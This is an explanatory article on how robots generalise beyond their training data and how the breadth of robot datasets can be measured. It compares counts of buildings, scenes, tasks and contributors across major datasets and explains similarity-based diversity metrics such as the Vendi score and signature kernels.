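# Generalisation in robot learning and how to measure the breadth of a robot's training experience

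## How robots learn from data, and why a new room can defeat them

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which machines acquire their behaviour from recorded examples or practice rather than from hand-written rules. Generalisation is how well that behaviour carries over to places, objects and tasks outside the training data. A robot tends to work where its surroundings resemble its training data, so how well it generalises depends heavily on how varied that data is. Researchers have no accepted measure of this variety and mostly count buildings, tasks or hours.

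Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose software for robots, ranked generalisation above agility and dexterity as the biggest challenge in robotics when it announced its model *π0.5* in 2025. The company pointed out that most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses where the objects and their positions never change. Even the robots in impressive videos have typically been trained on data from the scene shown or a very similar one.

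A policy is the learned program that turns camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction into movements. Suppose a policy for putting dishes in the sink was trained on a few hundred examples recorded in one kitchen. It works in that kitchen, but in the one next door the gripper closes beside the plate instead of on it. The window there is on the other side, so the light falls differently. The counter is five centimetres higher, and the cupboards have recessed grips instead of bar handles. The robot has parked at a slight angle, which changes its cameras' view of the sink. A drying rack and a pile of post sit on the worktop, which was bare in the first kitchen.

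A person would hardly notice these changes, and it isn't obvious which one made the robot fail. Changes in lighting often have little effect on recent policies. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of tests in simulation, found 90–100% success under new shadows, colour shifts and 500-fold changes in brightness. The same policies depended critically on the wrist camera staying close to its usual position. The robot's starting position also matters. In the simulated kitchens of *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a policy that succeeded 74% of the time in unaltered conditions lost about 8 percentage points when the robot started slightly out of place and 26 points at the largest displacement.

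A higher counter changes where the dishes appear in the camera image and also means the arm movement the robot learned no longer works. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) classifies changes as visual, semantic, behavioural or a combination of these. Clutter can also affect both the image and the movement required. In simulated tests in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), swapping the positions of two objects took a policy so far from its training data that further learning by trial and error did not fix the problem. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Physical Intelligence announcement, lists unfamiliar drawer handles among the remaining difficulties for a robot that could tidy kitchens in homes it had never entered.

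The problem has become smaller since then, but it remains. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported 237 successes in 420 attempts across 30 unfamiliar homes, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

### Learning by copying

Roboticists turned to learned policies after other approaches failed. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence describes this history in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a January 2026 podcast episode. Engineers first tried to write the rules themselves, but there were too many cases to cover. They then split the job into perception, planning and control and trained each part separately, but the connections between the parts kept failing. Next, they trained a single network to turn camera pixels into movement.

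Such a network needs examples. The usual kind is a demonstration, one recorded performance of a task, in which a person steers the robot remotely or holds its gripper. The recording pairs what the cameras showed at each moment with what the person did next. Behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, trains the policy to reproduce those pairings. Black and colleagues write the objective as

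$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell)\sim D}\; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

where $D$ is the collection of demonstrations, $o$ the observation (images and joint positions), $\ell$ the instruction in words, and $a$ the action that the person took, usually a short run of movements. Training adjusts the policy's internal numbers $\theta$ until it assigns the highest possible probability to what the demonstrators did. All the pressure in this formula falls on situations in $D$. It puts no direct constraint on what the policy does anywhere else.

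Robots that learn by copying demonstrations also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach. Tobi Springenberg, Hausman's colleague, describes a coffee-making robot that pressed the grounds so hard it almost lifted itself off the table. The demonstrators had only wanted to flatten the grounds. About 30 to 50 episodes with human corrections fixed the problem.

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and a reward signal marks what went well. In the 2025 podcast interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, told Dwarkesh Patel that imitation comes first because it gives the robot initial knowledge, without which practice would take far too long.

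Many current policies also benefit from internet data. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a general model already trained on images and text, so it can tell a plate from a sponge before it has controlled any robot. Developers then add a component that outputs continuous movements, often called an action expert, and train the combined model on robot data. According to Hausman, the earlier training is attractive because it gives the robot common sense, without which it would have to experience everything firsthand.

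Training usually has two stages, pretraining on broad data and then post-training on data closer to the intended job. Black and colleagues ran 280,000 training steps on a wide mixture, then 80,000 more on a selection that favoured household work and excluded robot episodes that failed or exceeded a set length.

Co-training means training one policy on several kinds of data at once. For π0.5, these included data from other robots, laboratory tasks, captioned web images and spoken step-by-step coaching. During pretraining, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, which is what the team would test. "The robot's experience" is therefore an imprecise phrase, because most of the data came from other robots or from sources that involved no robot.

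### Situations, and the gap between two distributions

At any moment, a policy has to cope with a situation, which is the state of the robot, the task and the surroundings taken together. One situation might be a folded arm, an instruction to clear up, and a plate at the left edge of a high counter. Moving the arm, the plate or the counter creates a different situation. The number of possible situations is effectively unlimited, so nobody can cover them by listing them.

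A robot's experience distribution is the range of situations in its training data and how often each occurs. Its deployment distribution is the range of situations it will meet in use and how often each will occur. Breadth is how much of the deployment distribution the experience distribution covers.

Whether a robot's training data counts as broad depends on where the robot will be used. Recordings from forty identical hotel kitchenettes are broad for a robot that will work in that hotel chain, but narrow for one that will work anywhere else. Physical Intelligence makes a related point about factories, where a robot on a production line meets such a narrow range of conditions that narrow data is enough.

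Coverage also depends on how common each variation is. Suppose that 70% of the kitchens a robot will work in have bar handles, 25% have knobs and 5% have recessed grips. Data collected only in kitchens with bar handles covers 70% of them, whether it runs to ten hours or ten thousand. An afternoon of data from kitchens with knobs may add more coverage than another year of data from kitchens with bar handles.

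The generalisation gap is the price of incomplete coverage. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) defines it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(f(X),Y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the policy, $X$ its input, $Y$ the right action and $L$ the penalty for a wrong one. The first term is the average error over $P$, everything the robot might meet. The second is the average error over the $n$ recorded examples. For a policy that has memorised one kitchen, the second term is almost zero, but the first could be very large.

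This gap can have two causes. The recordings may be too few, so the policy fits their accidental details, or they may come from the wrong places, so whole regions of $P$ are missing. Recording more in the same kitchen helps with the first problem but does almost nothing about the second.

Nobody can compute the first term for every kitchen in the world. Experimenters estimate it by running the robot in a few new places and comparing its success there with its success in familiar places, or with the success of a second policy trained on data from the test homes, as Black and colleagues did. Success also differs from the penalty in the formula, because a gripper two centimetres off course may incur a small penalty and still miss the plate.

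### Why hours mislead

Volume is the amount of data, measured in hours, demonstrations or gigabytes. It is easy to count, which probably explains much of its popularity, but it can grow indefinitely without breadth increasing.

Levine told Patel that the company's data is hard to compare in size with the data behind internet-trained models, because robot experience consists of time steps that are "very correlated with each other". The files are huge but probably contain comparatively little information. Later, discussing robot memory, he said more generally that a camera image closely resembles the one just before it, so each further observation adds much less new information than it contains.

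The training data for π0.5 includes about 400 hours of housework by mobile robots in about 100 homes. The model issues movement commands 50 times a second, and at that rate 400 hours comes to 72 million time steps. For predicting how the robot will perform in a new home, the effective sample size is much closer to the 100 homes than to the 72 million time steps.

Levine's reasoning about neighbouring moments also applies to whole demonstrations. Two demonstrations from the same kitchen on the same afternoon share a counter, a window, a camera mounting and an operator with particular habits. The hundredth demonstration in that kitchen may still teach the robot something about grasping wet plates, but it teaches very little about other people's counters.

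Collecting more data can stop helping even within a single task. While preparing a later model, π*0.6, Hausman's team worked on three tasks (building boxes, making espresso and folding laundry) and noticed that performance levelled off when they kept collecting data in the same way. This isn't direct evidence about new rooms, because it concerns doing a known job well, but it counts against the hope that more hours of data alone will prepare a robot for them. The team got past the plateau with a different kind of data, from the robot's own attempts, with rewards and human corrections.

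### "The only answer"

Hausman divides the problem of making robots useful into capability, generalisation and performance. Capability means that a model can learn any task for which people can collect data on a given robot, and he considers this largely achieved. Generalisation means that the robot works zero-shot in a new home, without further data collection or training there. Performance is the speed and reliability that a paying user would demand. He considers generalisation and performance to be open problems.

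Hausman says that diversity of data is "the only answer to generalization that we know" in machine learning. He has an interest here, since his company, Physical Intelligence, has a business that depends on large and varied datasets, and he was speaking on the podcast of an investment firm that it lists among its backers. He immediately adds a more modest claim, that diverse data should let a model generalise to a setting similar to one it has seen. This leaves open how similar the setting must be, and in which respects.

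Levine argues that once generalisation reaches a certain level, it becomes compositional, meaning that the model recombines familiar pieces in new ways, so the data need not contain every combination. He gives the example of a laundry robot that surprised its team. It picked up two shirts by accident, began folding one, and threw the other back in the bin when it got in the way. If he is right, a dataset can prepare a robot for far more situations than it records, and a list of its contents will understate its breadth.

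Physical Intelligence's later paper, *π0.7* (2026), also complicates "the only answer". It again calls broad and diverse data the key to generalisation, but adds that naively merging the sources does not give good results. The team had to label episodes with how the task was done, including its speed and quality, so that the model could tell them apart and benefit from the variety without learning to copy clumsy recordings.

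Systems that don't use a VLA raise a different challenge. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) put a general vision-language model in charge of a humanoid with a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The robot gathered up coffee bags and threw out spoiled cartons in a new kitchen, with no training data from that kitchen. One kitchen is thin evidence, and the general model learned from immensely diverse text and images, so the result doesn't refute Hausman's sentence, but it does weaken the assumption that the diversity must come from robots. However, in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that several recent Claude models, which are also general models, often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot.

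If robots generalise because their training data is diverse, it would be useful to know how diverse a given model's data is and where the model will therefore work. Alfred Lin of Sequoia asked Hausman roughly this, using "aperture" to mean the range of places where the company can deploy its robots. Hausman replied, "I don't have a very good estimate of what the aperture is," though he thought it was wider than he had expected. He said the way to find out is to test the finished model, and the company had released models openly partly so that others would do some of the testing.

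Testing is a more reliable way than inspection to find out where a robot will work. In a study for *Mobi-π* (2025), people drove a robot to the spot where they thought it would perform its task best, without being told how its policy had been trained. They got it close to the right objects but still often chose positions from which it failed.

Tracing a robot's skill back to its training data is hard. The model π0.7 made a reasonable attempt at loading an air fryer, although nobody had collected demonstrations of that task. After a long search for the source of the skill, the model's developer found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, plus some recordings from DROID, an open dataset made with a different robot arm.

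Part of the trouble is that diversity is not a strictly defined term for robot data, as Hausman concedes. A robot might perform one task in ten different ways, or it might pick up ten different glasses. He does not know how to compare the diversity of the two, and he doesn't think anyone else in the field fully does either.

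## What datasets count: buildings, scenes, tasks and people

Most people who publish a robot dataset describe its variety with counts. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey from November 2026 by Ye, Fu and colleagues, describes diversity as coverage of tasks, objects, scenes, viewpoints, instructions, robot bodies, sensors, behaviours and outcomes. A dataset can be wide in one of these respects and narrow in all the others. The survey also lists assessing diversity among the field's open challenges.

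Researchers count different things when they describe a robot dataset. For *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) gave 13 institutions the same robot arm on a wheeled desk and asked collectors to keep moving it to new places. For *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes a million demonstrations by humanoid robots in a purpose-built facility. For *RoboMIND 2.0*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) recorded six kinds of robot doing two-armed work.

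Some recent collections for training robots consist of video of human hands, filmed with head-mounted cameras. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) assembled one from footage supplied by university laboratories and industry partners. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) describe another, which their data company, Hub Labs, gathered from people filming their own work.

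| Dataset | Places | Tasks | People or robots | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, Khazatsky and colleagues | 564 scenes in 52 buildings | 86 verbs | 50 collectors | 350 hours |
| Open X-Embodiment, O'Neill and colleagues | 311 scenes, as counted by Khazatsky and colleagues | 527 skills, 160,266 tasks | 22 kinds of robot | over 1 million demonstrations |
| AgiBot World, *AgiBot World Colosseo* | 106 scenes in one facility | 217 tasks, 87 skills | 100 robots of one design | 2,976 hours |
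| RoboMIND 2.0, Hou and colleagues | one standardised collection environment | 759 tasks, 129 skills | 6 kinds of robot | over 1,000 hours |
| EgoVerse, Punamiya and colleagues | 240 scenes | 1,965 tasks | 2,087 demonstrators | 1,362 hours |
| HubEgo-100K, Amirian and colleagues | 15,548 environments | 56 task types | 12,227 contributors | 10,124 hours |

The unit in the second column changes from row to row, so HubEgo-100K having a figure 28 times as large as DROID's doesn't mean that its places are 28 times as varied.

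### What counts as a place

An environment is one physical place, such as a kitchen or an office, and a scene is one arrangement of a workspace within it. Dataset papers often use "scene" for the place itself or for something in between. Khazatsky and colleagues count a new scene only when the robot's workspace changes substantially, for instance when someone wheels the robot to another corner of the kitchen or into another room. Rearranging the objects or changing the tablecloth does not count. Two scenes can therefore share a kitchen, with the same cupboards and window. Their dataset averages about eleven scenes in each of its 52 buildings.

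All 106 scenes in *AgiBot World Colosseo* are in a 4,000-square-metre facility, where the team built domestic, retail, industrial, restaurant and office areas. The robots spent an average of 28 hours in each scene, compared with about 37 minutes in DROID.

Amirian and colleagues define an environment as one contributor paired with one of 11 setting types, such as a household, a workshop or a construction site. This undercounts sites when one bricklayer films on twenty of them, and overcounts when twenty people film in the same factory. The company describes the total as a close stand-in for the number of sites, and it may be, if these errors are small or roughly cancel. Outsiders can't easily check, because the company removed location data to protect the contributors' privacy.

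A dataset's total can be unclear even when its unit is clear. Punamiya and colleagues give 240 scenes as the figure for both the whole of EgoVerse and its industry half alone, although the academic half has 8 to 12 scenes per laboratory for each of its six shared tasks. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), which describes a collection of scanned places, reports its totals more carefully. It lists 1,589 released scans and 596 collection sites, 443 of them homes, and states that the sites belong to a broader inventory, so the number of scans should not be divided by the number of sites.

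It is easier to check the number of simulated rooms because anyone can inspect the files. RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens for training robots, has 2,500 scenes, which its makers produced by restyling a smaller set of rooms. *Physicl Scenes* (Liu, Jauhri and colleagues, 2026) counts 60 distinct rooms among them.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In the same comparison, an older collection called 3D-FRONT has 18,968 rooms and Physicl Scenes has 6,499, so 3D-FRONT is almost three times as large by room count. By floor area it is about a sixth as large, with 578,500 square metres against 3.32 million. Liu and colleagues count each public venue and outdoor space in Physicl Scenes as a room.

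### Four hard cases

Four hypothetical teams each report collecting data in fifty settings. The first rearranged a single kitchen fifty times, the second recorded in fifty identical flats in one tower, the third covered a laboratory table with fifty different tablecloths, and the fourth visited fifty separate houses in one city. One person did all the recording in the kitchen and at the table. Residents did the recording in the flats and houses, with one robot position or camera wearer in each home.

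| Case | Buildings | Scenes by DROID's rule | Environments by HubEgo's rule | Distinct layouts or looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kitchen, rearranged fifty times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Fifty identical flats in one tower | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1, before anyone moves in |
| One table, fifty tablecloths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Fifty houses in one city | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

None of these rules gives a sensible answer in every row. The rearranged kitchen should count as more than one setting, because a policy trained there sees plates in fifty positions and has to find them among different clutter. But the policy never sees another counter height or kind of handle. Fifty tablecloths teach it to ignore the colour of the table, which is useful but much narrower, yet all four rules give the tablecloths and the rearrangements the same total.

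If a robot trains in fifty flats in the same tower, every kitchen has the same cupboards at the same height, so counting fifty kitchens overstates how much the robot learns about kitchens. Counting only one would understate it, because the residents own different crockery and leave different things on the worktop, and the light varies by floor.

The fifty houses are a safe choice for training a robot that will work in that city. They are less safe for a robot that will work elsewhere, because all fifty may share the local building regulations, the same few kitchen suppliers and the same style of tap. They are still the best of the four collections for most purposes, but a count of fifty doesn't distinguish houses in one city from houses spread over fifty countries.

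### What counts as a task

Tasks are even harder to separate than places, because they have no physical boundaries. Suppose a robot puts each of 40 objects into each of 5 containers and wipes 10 surfaces. The same recordings contain 2 tasks if we count verbs (putting and wiping), 50 if we count pairs of verb and object, and 210 if we count full instructions, such as "put the red mug in the sink". If annotators word every instruction in three ways, counting distinct sentences gives 630.

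Published totals for the same dataset vary just as much. Khazatsky and colleagues count 2 verbs in RT-1, an older dataset of 130,000 demonstrations, while Hou and colleagues list 8 skills and 700 tasks. For Open X-Embodiment, Khazatsky and colleagues count 217 verbs, while O'Neill and colleagues report 527 skills and 160,266 tasks. That task count is more than 700 times the verb count.

Such differences mislead readers when authors copy totals into comparison tables. *AgiBot World Colosseo* and the paper by Hou and colleagues both have a "Skill" column that lists 86 for DROID and 13 for an earlier dataset, BridgeData V2. The 86 is a count of verbs. When Khazatsky and colleagues counted verbs in both datasets, they found 86 in DROID and 82 in BridgeData V2, so almost all of the gap in the tables comes from mixing two definitions.

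Khazatsky and colleagues counted verbs because a program can extract them from written instructions, and because they thought verbs often reflect the variety of behaviour better than verb-object pairs. Counting verbs makes sense when a dataset contains the same grasp on a hundred different toys. It works less well for a verb such as "open", which covers quite different movements for a drawer, a jar and an umbrella. Synonyms can also cause the same behaviour to be counted more than once, so the team used a language model to merge them.

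Very fine counts have another problem, which is that they turn back into volume. Amirian and colleagues divide the same recordings into 30 work categories, 56 task types or 62,605 distinct written descriptions. They fitted power laws, relations in which each doubling of one quantity multiplies another by a fixed factor:

$$N(h) \propto h^{b}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hours and $N$ is the number of distinct items in those hours. For descriptions, $b$ is 0.97, so doubling the hours nearly doubles the number of distinct descriptions. About four in five episodes have a description that no other episode shares, so counting descriptions is fairly close to counting episodes. For verbs, $b$ is 0.34, so doubling the hours adds only about 27% more distinct verbs. The company sensibly measures breadth by vocabulary instead of by descriptions.

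The number of demonstrations in a dataset also depends on what its makers choose to count. The makers of the RH20T dataset reported 110,000 demonstrations, but Khazatsky and colleagues reduced this to 13,000 because the original figure counted each camera's recording as a separate demonstration. They also left about 16,000 unsuccessful attempts out of the total for their own dataset, DROID. AGIBOT, the company behind AgiBot World, includes 1,369 failed attempts by trained policies in a 2026 release of 11,430 demonstrations across 14 tasks, because it intends the data for learning from trial and error.

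### What counts as a person

The variety a new person adds depends on the kind of data. In robot data, a new operator changes the style of movement but not the robot's arms or cameras. In head-camera video, a new person also brings different hands and a different camera height. Punamiya and colleagues saw consistent differences between demonstrators in timing, coordination and hand paths, even when all had the same instructions.

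DROID's 50 collectors and HubEgo's 12,227 contributors also differed widely in how much data each person recorded. DROID averages seven hours per collector. The median contributor to HubEgo-100K recorded 21 minutes, and 2,824 contributors recorded an hour or more.

### What the totals leave out

A total count of environments, contributors or tasks does not show how evenly the data is spread across them. Amirian and colleagues also publish, for every axis, the number of equally used items that would give the same spread. HubEgo's 15,548 environments are equivalent to 7,244 equally used ones, its 12,227 contributors to 5,666, its 56 task types to 31 and its 56 phone models to about 16. Most dataset papers report less than this. But the correction accounts only for uneven use, and treats any two environments as completely different even if they are similar.

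Unevenness may matter less than these reductions suggest. Khazatsky and colleagues argue that the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations of a task is less important than the difference between none and ten. If so, it is worth including many rarely recorded tasks, and a measure that gives those tasks little weight will undervalue a dataset that has them. In their own dataset, DROID, the 20 scenes with the most demonstrations contain 7,362 of them, about a tenth of the data in less than 4% of the scenes.

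A total also doesn't measure how different the items are, as the identical flats show, or whether the features of a place vary independently. Suppose ten kitchens have white cupboards and a sink on the left, and ten have wooden cupboards and a sink on the right. A policy trained in them can learn to reach left whenever it sees white. This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data by coincidence and fails elsewhere. Twenty kitchens with all four combinations would remove the shortcut, but there would still be twenty kitchens, two kinds of cupboard and two sink positions.

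Real collections link people and places in this way. About 78% of HubEgo's contributors recorded in only one type of setting, so one person's habits nearly always appear with that person's own workshop or kitchen. In a small part of EgoVerse, Punamiya and colleagues assigned 16 demonstrators to 16 scenes according to a plan so that they could study people and scenes separately.

Most importantly for anyone choosing a dataset, a total does not show how many of the items resemble the places where the robot will work. About 83% of the hours in HubEgo-100K come from workplace settings, including trades that people carry out in homes. The household part is about 1,760 hours, and it is unclear how useful the rest would be for a robot that will tidy living rooms. The company also rebalanced the hours so that no task type would dominate, but Amirian and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of tasks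 no longer reflects how often each task occurs in the world.

### The case for counting buildings

The number of separate buildings is still a better measure of breadth than it first appears. Moving a robot to a new building changes the counter height, the handles, the window, the floor, the reflections in the oven door and whatever the residents left on the table, all at once and without anyone having to think of them. A researcher who varies a laboratory setup from a checklist changes only what is on it, and the robot may well fail later because of something the checklist left out.

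DROID offers some support for this. In its demonstrations, the points where the gripper first closed covered more of the space around the robot than in earlier datasets. Khazatsky and colleagues attribute this to constantly moving the robot, whereas earlier teams had mostly worked at similar tabletops. The dataset has 1,417 camera viewpoints, an average of two and a half per scene. Training on demonstrations from a wide range of scenes also worked better than training on the same number from only 20 scenes.

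A robot that has to work in other people's buildings needs to learn much of the variation between places that some dataset makers treat as a nuisance. Hou and colleagues collected RoboMIND 2.0 in what they describe as a unified and standardised environment, which they present as a way to minimise "noise and bias introduced by environmental variations". Their settings include kitchens, supermarkets and assembly lines, so they did not want uniform data. Standard procedures are still useful for recording clean movements and comparing robots, which were among the team's aims.

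A purpose-built facility can also reproduce settings that travelling collectors miss. *AgiBot World Colosseo* reports full-scale replicas of shops and industrial workplaces. These settings had barely appeared in earlier robot datasets, and collecting data in more university buildings would not have added them.

How well a count of buildings measures breadth therefore depends on how the team picks them. If the team draws them from the range of places where the robot will work, each new building is likely to add differences that matter, including ones the team didn't list. Buildings picked because they are nearest tend to resemble each other, so the count will rise faster than the breadth.

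### Testing the number of buildings as a measure

Social scientists have developed checks for measures of things that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or self-esteem. In the position paper *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) apply these checks to 135 image and text datasets presented as more diverse. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for wanting diverse data, and for about three quarters, the makers did not discuss the limits of their collection method. Of two datasets described as having "diverse weather", one used nine weather categories and the other used three. Some makers assumed that a larger dataset must be more diverse.

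*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that researchers still define diversity in several ways and that it is often unclear which definition a given paper uses.

Zhao and colleagues ask dataset makers to define what they mean by diversity, choose an observable measure of it, and then test whether that measure gives consistent results when repeated (reliability) and measures what it is supposed to (validity). They use the example of Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million photographs whose makers wanted geographic diversity. The makers inferred each photograph's country from its caption, a method that can confuse the US state of Georgia with the country. They also recorded only the country, which left out all the differences within it. Counting buildings has the same weakness at a smaller scale, since it leaves out the differences between rooms.

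Applied to robots, the definition might be the range of physical surroundings that a policy has been trained in, compared with the range it will be used in. The number of buildings would be the observable stand-in. It does well on the simplest test of reliability, which is whether people who count separately agree. Two people with the same list of addresses should reach nearly the same total, unless they disagree about whether terraced houses or connected hospital wings are separate buildings. They would probably agree less often about the number of scenes, because they would have to judge whether a change to the workspace was "substantial".

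A stricter test is whether another team, following the same instructions in another 52 buildings, would collect equally varied data. For DROID, that probably depends on the collectors, because Khazatsky and colleagues deliberately let them choose the scenes and tasks. Two teams could each visit 52 buildings and record very different kitchens.

Validity is harder to establish. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) recommends the same checks for language data, and its example is a measure of dialect diversity that covers only a few major dialects. Such a measure lacks content validity because it leaves out much of what it is meant to describe. A count of buildings has the same fault when the dataset lacks whole types of building, because the total is the same for fifty offices as for fifty homes.

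Another test is whether different measures of the same thing agree, which Zhao and colleagues call convergent validity. The evidence is discouraging, at least for comparisons between datasets. Open X-Embodiment has about three times as many scenes as AgiBot World, yet *AgiBot World Colosseo* reports that policies pretrained on AgiBot World did 30% better on average than those pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. This shows that the number of scenes can't be used to rank datasets that also differ in their robots, quality checks and task lengths. It doesn't prove that scenes are unimportant, because of those other differences and because the result comes from AgiBot World's own makers.

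Liu and colleagues found something similar for computer vision. They trained a program to pick out objects in 3D scans and tested it on unfamiliar real rooms. Its score fell from 15.0 to 9.6 when they added 3D-FRONT, which has 18,968 rooms, to the training data. Adding Physicl Scenes, which has about a third as many rooms, raised the score to 19.4.

A good measure should also not closely track things it is not meant to measure, a property called discriminant validity, so a count of environments should not simply rise with the amount of data. In HubEgo-100K it nearly does, because task types with more hours have proportionally more environments. If a policy trained on this data did best at the tasks with the most environments, nobody could tell whether the environments or the hours had made the difference. To separate the two, a team has to hold the hours fixed while changing the number of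 environments.

The remaining check is to train a policy and see whether it works somewhere new. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of evidence for 48.5% of the datasets, but they are wary of it because a model's score can rise when it learns a shortcut, even if the data is no more diverse. Their objection is weaker for robots. Breadth is defined by the places where the robot will work, so success in unfamiliar buildings is close to what people want to know, and a shortcut learned in the training kitchens will often fail there. But a single success rate also depends on the policy's design, its earlier training on internet data and the difficulty of the test. It can validate the number of buildings as a measure of breadth only if those factors stay the same while the training buildings change.

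## Metrics computed from the data itself

Some researchers compute diversity from the recordings, based on how similar each demonstration is to every other, rather than by counting kitchens. This avoids the problem of defining a separate kitchen, but the researchers still have to decide what counts as similar.

Most of these metrics are computed in the same way. A program turns each demonstration into a list of numbers (a vector), or into a path if the numbers change over time. A similarity function then scores every pair of demonstrations, usually from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The scores for $n$ demonstrations form an $n \times n$ table $K$, which a formula reduces to a single number.

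The vectors often come from an image encoder, a neural network already trained on a large collection of pictures. It converts an image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called an embedding. Similar pictures should get similar embeddings, but which pictures count as similar depends on what the encoder learned to do.

### The effective number

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed their formula from ecology. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten species, but if nearly all its trees are oaks, the effective number is close to one. The Vendi score extends this idea to items that are partly alike:

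$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They add up to 1, and each is the share of the collection's variety that lies along one independent direction. The part in brackets is their entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. Its exponential is the effective number, which is how many completely distinct items would be as diverse as the collection. It ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common.

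Averaging the similarities would be simpler, but it can hide shortcuts. In the earlier example of twenty kitchens, white cupboards always went with a sink on the left. If two kitchens score 1 for matching in both respects, 0.5 for matching in one and 0 for matching in neither, the average similarity is 0.5. It is still 0.5 if the twenty kitchens are spread evenly over all four combinations of cupboard colour and sink position. The Vendi score rises from 2 to 2.8 because the evenly spread collection doesn't have the shortcut.

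Another way to summarise $K$ is to take its determinant. If each demonstration is represented as an arrow of length one, with similar demonstrations pointing in similar directions, the determinant is the square of the volume of the box that the arrows span. If two arrows coincide, the box is flat and its volume is zero. Friedman and Dieng point out that a single exact duplicate therefore gives the whole dataset a score of zero, however varied the rest may be.

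Suppose a dataset has four demonstrations of putting a plate in a sink. Two near-duplicates start with the plate on the left, and two start with it on the right. The table gives the results for four similarity functions.

| Similarity within pairs | Similarity across pairs | Eigenvalues of $K/4$ | Effective number | Determinant of $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.475, 0.475, 0.025, 0.025 | 2.4 | 0.036 |
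| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.725, 0.225, 0.025, 0.025 | 2.1 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same four recordings, and only the similarity function changes. A function that compares gripper paths might rate the left and right pairs as completely dissimilar. One that compares images might score them 0.5, because all four recordings show the same counter and window. The near-duplicates count as separate experiences if the function is very sensitive and as identical if it is coarse.

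Real collections show the same dependence. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of photographs using embeddings from Inception, a network that classifies images by their main object. ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, scored about 44, while a large collection of bedroom photographs scored only 9. Inception gives bedrooms similar embeddings, but the differences between the rooms would probably matter to a robot that has to make the beds. When Friedman and Dieng compared raw pixels instead, the score mostly reflected differences in brightness and colour.

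The formula involves a choice too. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of scores with an adjustable order, $q$:

$$VS_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score corresponds to $q$ approaching 1. Orders below 1 give more weight to rare items, which suits anyone who agrees with Khazatsky and colleagues that a few demonstrations of a rare task are worth a lot. Higher orders mostly reflect common items. At order 2, the scores in the first two rows of the table fall to 2.2 and 1.7.

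Vendi scores are also hard to compute for large datasets. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) notes that with a common type of similarity function, the exact calculation requires too much computation above about 20,000 items, and Open X-Embodiment has more than a million demonstrations. Researchers can score a sample instead, but the paper also notes that a sample's score differs from that of the population it came from, so they should compare it only with the scores of equally large samples from other datasets.

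### Comparing whole movements

Demonstrations are harder to compare than photographs. Two people may put a plate in the sink with nearly identical movements, but one takes eight seconds while the other pauses and takes twelve. Five seconds in, the first is lowering the plate and the second is still reaching for it, so a moment-by-moment comparison would make the movements look different. The recordings also combine images, joint positions and motor commands.

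Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, address this with the signature transform, a tool from the mathematics of paths. At each time step they turn the camera image into an embedding and attach the robot's state and action. The demonstration becomes a single point $x$ moving through a space with many dimensions. Its signature is a list of integrals:

$$\varphi(x) = \Big(1,\; \int dx(u_1),\; \int_{u_1<u_2} dx(u_1)\otimes dx(u_2),\; \dots\Big)$$

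The first integral gives the net change in each coordinate. The next combines changes in pairs of coordinates and depends on which came first. Suppose one gripper moves 10 cm right and then 10 cm down, and another makes the same moves in the opposite order. Their net changes are identical, but the entry for "right before down" is 100 for the first gripper and 0 for the second. Later integrals add finer detail about the shape of the path.

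Speed has no effect on these integrals, so the eight-second and twelve-second performances can have the same signature. To compare two signatures, a program multiplies their matching entries, adds the products and rescales the sum so that every demonstration has a similarity of 1 with itself. This similarity function is the signature kernel. Sirigiri and colleagues put these similarities into $K$ and calculate the same entropy as in the Vendi score.

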